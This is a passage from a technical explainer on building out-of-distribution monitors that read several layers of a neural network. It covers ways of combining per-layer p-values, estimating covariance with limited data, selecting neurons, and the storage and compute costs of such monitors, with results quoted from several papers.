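The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when layers carry redundant information. If three layers always gave the same p-value, the corrected monitors would flag only 1.67% of normal inputs, a third of the 5% the engineer allowed.

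To avoid this, the engineer can combine the layers into one score before setting a threshold. One option is to take the smallest of the three p-values for each held-out normal input, then set the threshold so that 5% of these values fall below it. The threshold will be close to 5% if the layers give nearly the same p-values and close to 1.7% if they are independent. The layer p-values should come from a different set of normal inputs than the final threshold does.

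The same approach works for Fisher's method, whose standard threshold assumes that layers are independent. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a CIFAR-10 monitor wrongly accepted 24.1% of unfamiliar images using the last layer alone and 7.5% using Fisher's method to combine nearest-neighbour scores across layers. Calibrating the combined score on normal images would allow a monitor to use Fisher's method without assuming independence. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that can calibrate an existing detector in this way.

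The resulting 5% false-alarm rate applies to each input, so a monitor that checks ten frames per second would still raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, whether it reads one layer or twenty.

### Combining p-values with a guarantee

Calibration controls false alarms, but how the scores are combined still affects what the monitor detects. For example, a plain sum misses an anomaly that raises one score by as much as it lowers another. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues use this example in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) to argue for testing the scores separately and then combining their p-values.

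Their procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with

α · i / (K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The monitor raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its threshold. For three layers and α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. P-values of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.025 trigger an alarm because the third is below 0.027. Bonferroni would not raise one, because all three values are above 0.0167. With p-values of 0.012, 0.40 and 0.60, Bonferroni would raise an alarm and this procedure would not. The procedure is therefore more sensitive than Bonferroni to anomalies that show up moderately at several layers.

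The sum in the denominator makes the bound valid for any dependence between layers. Magesh and colleagues also divide every threshold by 1 + ε to allow for chance differences between calibration sets. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate then stays below α with a probability the engineer chooses in advance. This guarantee is stronger than the usual one, which holds only on average over calibration sets. A smaller ε makes the monitor more sensitive but requires more calibration data.

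The procedure was tested on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 calibration images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The eleven scores are five Mahalanobis scores and five Gram-matrix scores from different layers, plus the energy score.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, penultimate | Mahalanobis, five layers | All eleven scores | All eleven, Bonferroni |
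|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.8% | 87.9% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | 85.5% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| LSUN | 91.0% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| iSUN | 90.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 96.8% |

Using five layers instead of only the penultimate one raised detection by 5 to 11 percentage points with the same kind of score, though Magesh and colleagues didn't compare the combination with the best single layer. Using the Bonferroni correction lowered detection by only about one point here and by at most 3.4 points with a DenseNet. An alarm that required at least half of the eleven scores to exceed their thresholds did much worse, detecting 81.1% of the house numbers.

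*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes MaSF, a monitor that takes the maximum of each channel and computes its p-value relative to training images of the predicted class. MaSF then merges the channels in each layer with Simes' method, which multiplies the i-th smallest of m p-values by m/i and takes the lowest result. For example, four channels with p-values of 0.01, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 give 0.04, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.80, so the layer's score is 0.04. MaSF converts this score into a p-value for the layer, merges the layers with Fisher's method, and ranks the total against the totals for held-out normal images.

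This last step makes the guarantee valid even though the layers are dependent. However, if the network assigns a familiar image to the wrong class, MaSF compares it with images from that class. With 95% accuracy and a 5% threshold, the bound on false alarms on familiar images rises to 9.75%. This bound assumes the worst case, in which MaSF rejects every misclassified image, as a monitor meant to catch errors should.

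With false alarms at 5%, MaSF detected an average of 96.4% of unfamiliar images across 18 tests. A version using only one layer near the end of the network reached at most 64.7%, but Haroush and colleagues didn't test earlier layers alone. They also used training images to set the inner p-values and the final ranking in these tests, which breaks the guarantee, though they report that using held-out images made no meaningful difference.

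Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, compared a combination of layers with each layer alone. They tested two medical language models, one for eye medicine and one for mental health. At layers 7, 15 and 22, their monitor switches off the most active neurons, a few at a time, until the meaning of the answer changes. They expected answers to unfamiliar questions to change sooner. The monitor converts each layer's result into a p-value and doubles the mean of the three, which gives a valid p-value however the three depend on one another. The table gives the AUROC for two sets of unfamiliar questions.

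| Model and questions | Best single layer | Bonferroni | Doubled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye medicine, COVID-19 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Eye medicine, medical exams | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mental health, COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mental health, medical exams | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The doubled mean beat the best single layer in all four cases, while Bonferroni never did. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so Bonferroni's strictness can't explain its lower scores. It uses only the smallest p-value and ignores mild evidence from the other layers. Gupta and colleagues compared four merging rules on the test data, which may slightly favour the winner. The false-alarm rate for the mental-health model exceeded its bound at some high thresholds. They suggest this happened because the calibration questions did not represent the training data well enough.

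### More features need more data

The four stages of a ResNet-50 produce 3,840 pooled channels in total, 2,048 of them in the last stage. The covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis distance is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d features.

| Features | Covariance entries to estimate |
|---|---|
| Last stage only (2,048) | 2.1 million |
| Four stages, a separate matrix for each | 2.8 million |
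| Four stages, one joint matrix (3,840) | 7.4 million |

The main problem is having enough images, because the distance uses the inverse of the matrix, which doesn't exist if there are too few. With ten classes, the last stage's matrix needs at least 2,058 images and the joint matrix at least 3,850. Storage is a smaller problem, since even the joint matrix takes only about 59 megabytes as 32-bit numbers.

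Results are still unreliable near these minimums. If the features were Gaussian, using 5,000 training images would inflate the average squared distance of a familiar image outside the training set to about 1.7 times its true value with the last stage and 4.3 times with the joint matrix. With 50,000 images, these factors fall to 1.04 and 1.08. Calibration can correct the overall inflation, but not the errors in how the distance weights different directions.

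Separate matrices are therefore a sensible compromise for small datasets. They need only a third more entries than the last stage's matrix alone, but they can't detect an unusual combination of normal readings from different stages.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which Lee and colleagues use for the 2,048 features of their detector monitor. If Σ₀ is the estimated covariance, m the average variance and I the identity matrix, they use

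Σ = (1 − ρ)Σ₀ + ρmI,

where a formula sets ρ from the familiar data. Suppose two directions have estimated variances of 0.01 and 1.99, so m = 1, and ρ is 0.1. The smaller variance becomes 0.109. A deviation of 0.5 in that direction then adds 2.3 to the squared distance instead of 25. This prevents false alarms if the variance looked small only by chance, but it hides real anomalies if the variance really is small.

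Calibration also uses data. Lee and colleagues use half of their familiar images to estimate the class means and covariance, a quarter to correct for box size, and a quarter to rank new scores.

Haroush and colleagues suspect that the 2018 Mahalanobis ensemble did so badly on some CIFAR-100 tests because of a shortage of data. For its failure on house numbers, the choice of layer weights is a better explanation. The ensemble did well on house numbers with the same network and training images when its weights came from other house-number images, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason it failed there.

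### Keeping fewer neurons

A monitor can also use fewer features by ignoring some neurons. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) rank neurons by their influence on the class score. Cheng and colleagues did the same for the first on-off monitors, but Hashemi and colleagues sum the absolute derivatives over many familiar images of the class. The ranking does not require examples of anomalies.

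Their monitor combines two earlier designs. It clusters each class's training vectors, as the box monitor does, and fits a Gaussian interval to every neuron in each cluster. They applied it to the 64-neuron last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and set the threshold to accept 90% of correctly classified images. They then tested the monitor only on images that the network misclassified.

| Neurons kept | Ordinary images | Black and white specks | CIFAR-100 | Average of all 11 tests |
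|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| 75% | 17.7% | 12.4% | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| 25% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 21.1% |

Keeping only 16 of the 64 neurons reduced the average share of errors caught by about two percentage points. But keeping 48 neurons did worse than keeping 16, so the ranking may not identify the useful neurons well. Even with all 64 neurons, the monitor missed more than three quarters of the errors. Hashemi and colleagues didn't compare the ranking with random selection, and they left combining several layers to future work.

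Haroush and colleagues tried selecting channels at random across all layers. With 10% of the channels, MaSF's average detection rate fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. With 5%, it fell to 94.5%, and the rate in the hardest test fell from 83.7% to 78.5%. The channels evidently contain much of the same information, so a random subset is worth trying before a more elaborate ranking.

In 2025, Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept all the channels but summarised them with a series of statistical tests. Their monitor, DROOD, works as follows:

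1. It takes the maximum of each channel and finds how extreme that value is among training images of each class.
2. It estimates how likely this result is for each class and adds the log-likelihoods of all channels in the layer. With ten classes, this leaves ten numbers per layer.
3. It measures the average distance from these ten numbers to those of the five nearest training images.
4. It converts each layer's distance into a p-value using validation images and multiplies the p-values together.

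For the four stages of a ResNet-50, DROOD would reduce 3,840 channels to 40 numbers, then to four p-values and finally to one score. It avoids a large covariance matrix by treating the channels as independent, so it can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. It also treats the layers as independent, but this doesn't distort the false-alarm rate because Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues set the final threshold on validation images.

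On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, DROOD had an AUROC of 0.971 for CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.964 for MaSF. Both are surprisingly high, since the best monitors in the OpenOOD comparisons reached about 0.91 on this test. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues also chose five neighbours because that number gave the best results, which may have helped DROOD.

Using fewer features doesn't always reduce computation. DROOD estimates each likelihood by summing one small Gaussian curve per training image of the class. With 4,000 images per class, ten classes and 3,840 channels, it sums about 154 million curves per input, unless the engineer calculates the likelihoods in advance and stores them in a table.

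### Choosing layers without anomalies

Extra layers can weaken a monitor even when its false-alarm rate stays fixed. Suppose one layer gives a p-value of 0.01. Fisher's method on that layer alone gives a total of 9.2, above the 5% threshold of 6.0, so the monitor raises an alarm. Adding two independent layers with p-values of 0.5 each raises the total to 12.0 but the threshold to 12.6, so the monitor no longer raises an alarm.

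Layers chosen because they detect known anomalies may not detect other anomalies. In the ResNet-34 that Magesh and colleagues tested, Mahalanobis scores at layers 2, 3 and 5 often detected LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN images but rarely detected house numbers. Layer 4 responded more often to house numbers than to images from the other three datasets. An engineer who selected layers using LSUN images might have dropped layer 4, the most useful layer for detecting house numbers.

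*Catalyst* illustrates a similar risk. It compared familiar and unfamiliar images at each stage of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and kept only the last stage, because the statistics of the two groups overlapped heavily at the first three. This was true for every dataset it tested, but the result depends on those datasets and on the statistics used. With other scores, early layers have worked well for noise and textures.

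MaSF adds to the evidence from Gram matrices that a monitor doesn't need examples of anomalies. The table shows detection rates for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Monitor | Data used to set layer weights | House numbers | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble | Anomalies from the test dataset | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | Adversarial images | 41.9% | 56.6% |
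| Gram matrices | Normal images only | 80.8% | 96.6% |
| MaSF | Normal images only | 89.7% | 98.2% |

MaSF, which uses no anomalies for tuning, nearly matched the ensemble tuned on house numbers and beat the one tuned on LSUN. Tuning on the wrong anomalies can therefore be worse than using none, though MaSF also uses a different score.

Rules that use only normal data have weaknesses as well. Weighting all layers equally includes poor layers along with good ones. A rule based on the network's structure, such as the task boundary of Lee and colleagues, is easy to apply but selects the same layers for every kind of anomaly. The entropy rule in *Mysteries of the Deep* adapts to the familiar dataset, and its search takes little compute because it only averages stored scores. Even a 24-layer network has only 10,903 combinations of up to five layers that include the last one.

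However, the rule needs enough familiar images to estimate the entropy. Rai and colleagues found large swings in AUROC when they changed the number of histogram bins, but that test had fewer than 1,000 familiar images. With BioMedCLIP, detection eventually got worse as they added more of the layers that their version of the rule selected. *Mysteries of the Deep* likewise found the largest gains with three to six well-chosen layers.

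Voyager, by De la Jara and colleagues, is a compromise because it learns from general examples of unfamiliar images. Training takes about two minutes and less than a gigabyte of memory, so the main work is collecting suitable examples.

If an engineer has several kinds of anomaly, it is safer to tune the monitor on all but one kind and test it on the one left out. Repeating this for each kind shows how well the choice of layers carries over to anomalies not used in tuning. Knowing which anomalies to expect can also help. Haroush and colleagues found that giving the final layer more weight improved detection of near-OOD images, but an engineer can only take advantage of this if they expect such images.

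### Storage and computing

Early feature maps are much larger than their pooled summaries. For a picture 224 pixels on each side, the four stages of a ResNet-50 output the following:

| Stage | Full feature map | Activations | Pooled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 × 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 2 | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 3 | 1,024 × 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 2,048 |
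| Total | | 1,505,280 | 3,840 |

At four bytes per number, the full maps take about 6 megabytes per picture and the pooled values about 15 kilobytes. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the full maps take 7.7 terabytes and the pooled values 20 gigabytes. A full high-definition frame has about 41 times as many pixels, so its maps would take about 250 megabytes, while its pooled values would still take 15 kilobytes.

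These figures matter most when an engineer saves activations to train a monitor or keeps them for a nearest-neighbour search. During operation, the monitor can pool each map as soon as the network produces it, then discard the map. Saving full maps makes sense mainly when position matters, as it may for small missed objects.

Calculating the scores also takes time. Haroush and colleagues timed three types of score on every convolutional layer of MobileNet-V2, a small network for devices with limited computing power. The network took 12.4 milliseconds per run. MaSF's scores added 11.6 milliseconds, Mahalanobis distances 28.7 and Gram matrices 393.6. Using 10% of the channels should reduce MaSF's time about tenfold. A multi-layer monitor can take far longer than the network it checks, although detector monitors that read a few pooled layers have taken less than a millisecond.

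The language-model monitor of Gupta and colleagues needs a lot of computation for a different reason. Each time it switches off more neurons, at each of three layers, it has to generate the answer again and use another language model to check whether the meaning has changed. This may be acceptable for occasional medical questions, but not for a monitor that must respond immediately.

### When the inner layers are out of reach

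A monitor can't read inner layers if the supplier runs the model on its own servers and returns only answers or class scores, or delivers a sealed program or chip that outputs only the final result. Gupta and colleagues could switch off neurons in their two medical models because the models are publicly available. They couldn't have done this with GPT-4o, which they used to compare the answers, because OpenAI provides it only as a service.

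Some suppliers return a final feature vector along with the answer, which is enough for a single-layer monitor. Otherwise, the engineer can monitor the inputs and outputs or run a second network whose layers are accessible. A second network can detect unfamiliar inputs, but its activations don't show how the supplier's model processed them.

An engineer who is still negotiating with the supplier could ask for pooled activations as an extra output. For a ResNet-50, this means 3,840 numbers per image, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal the network's weights. The agreement should also require notice of model updates, because retraining can change the normal range of every layer, and the engineer would then have to fit and calibrate the monitor again.
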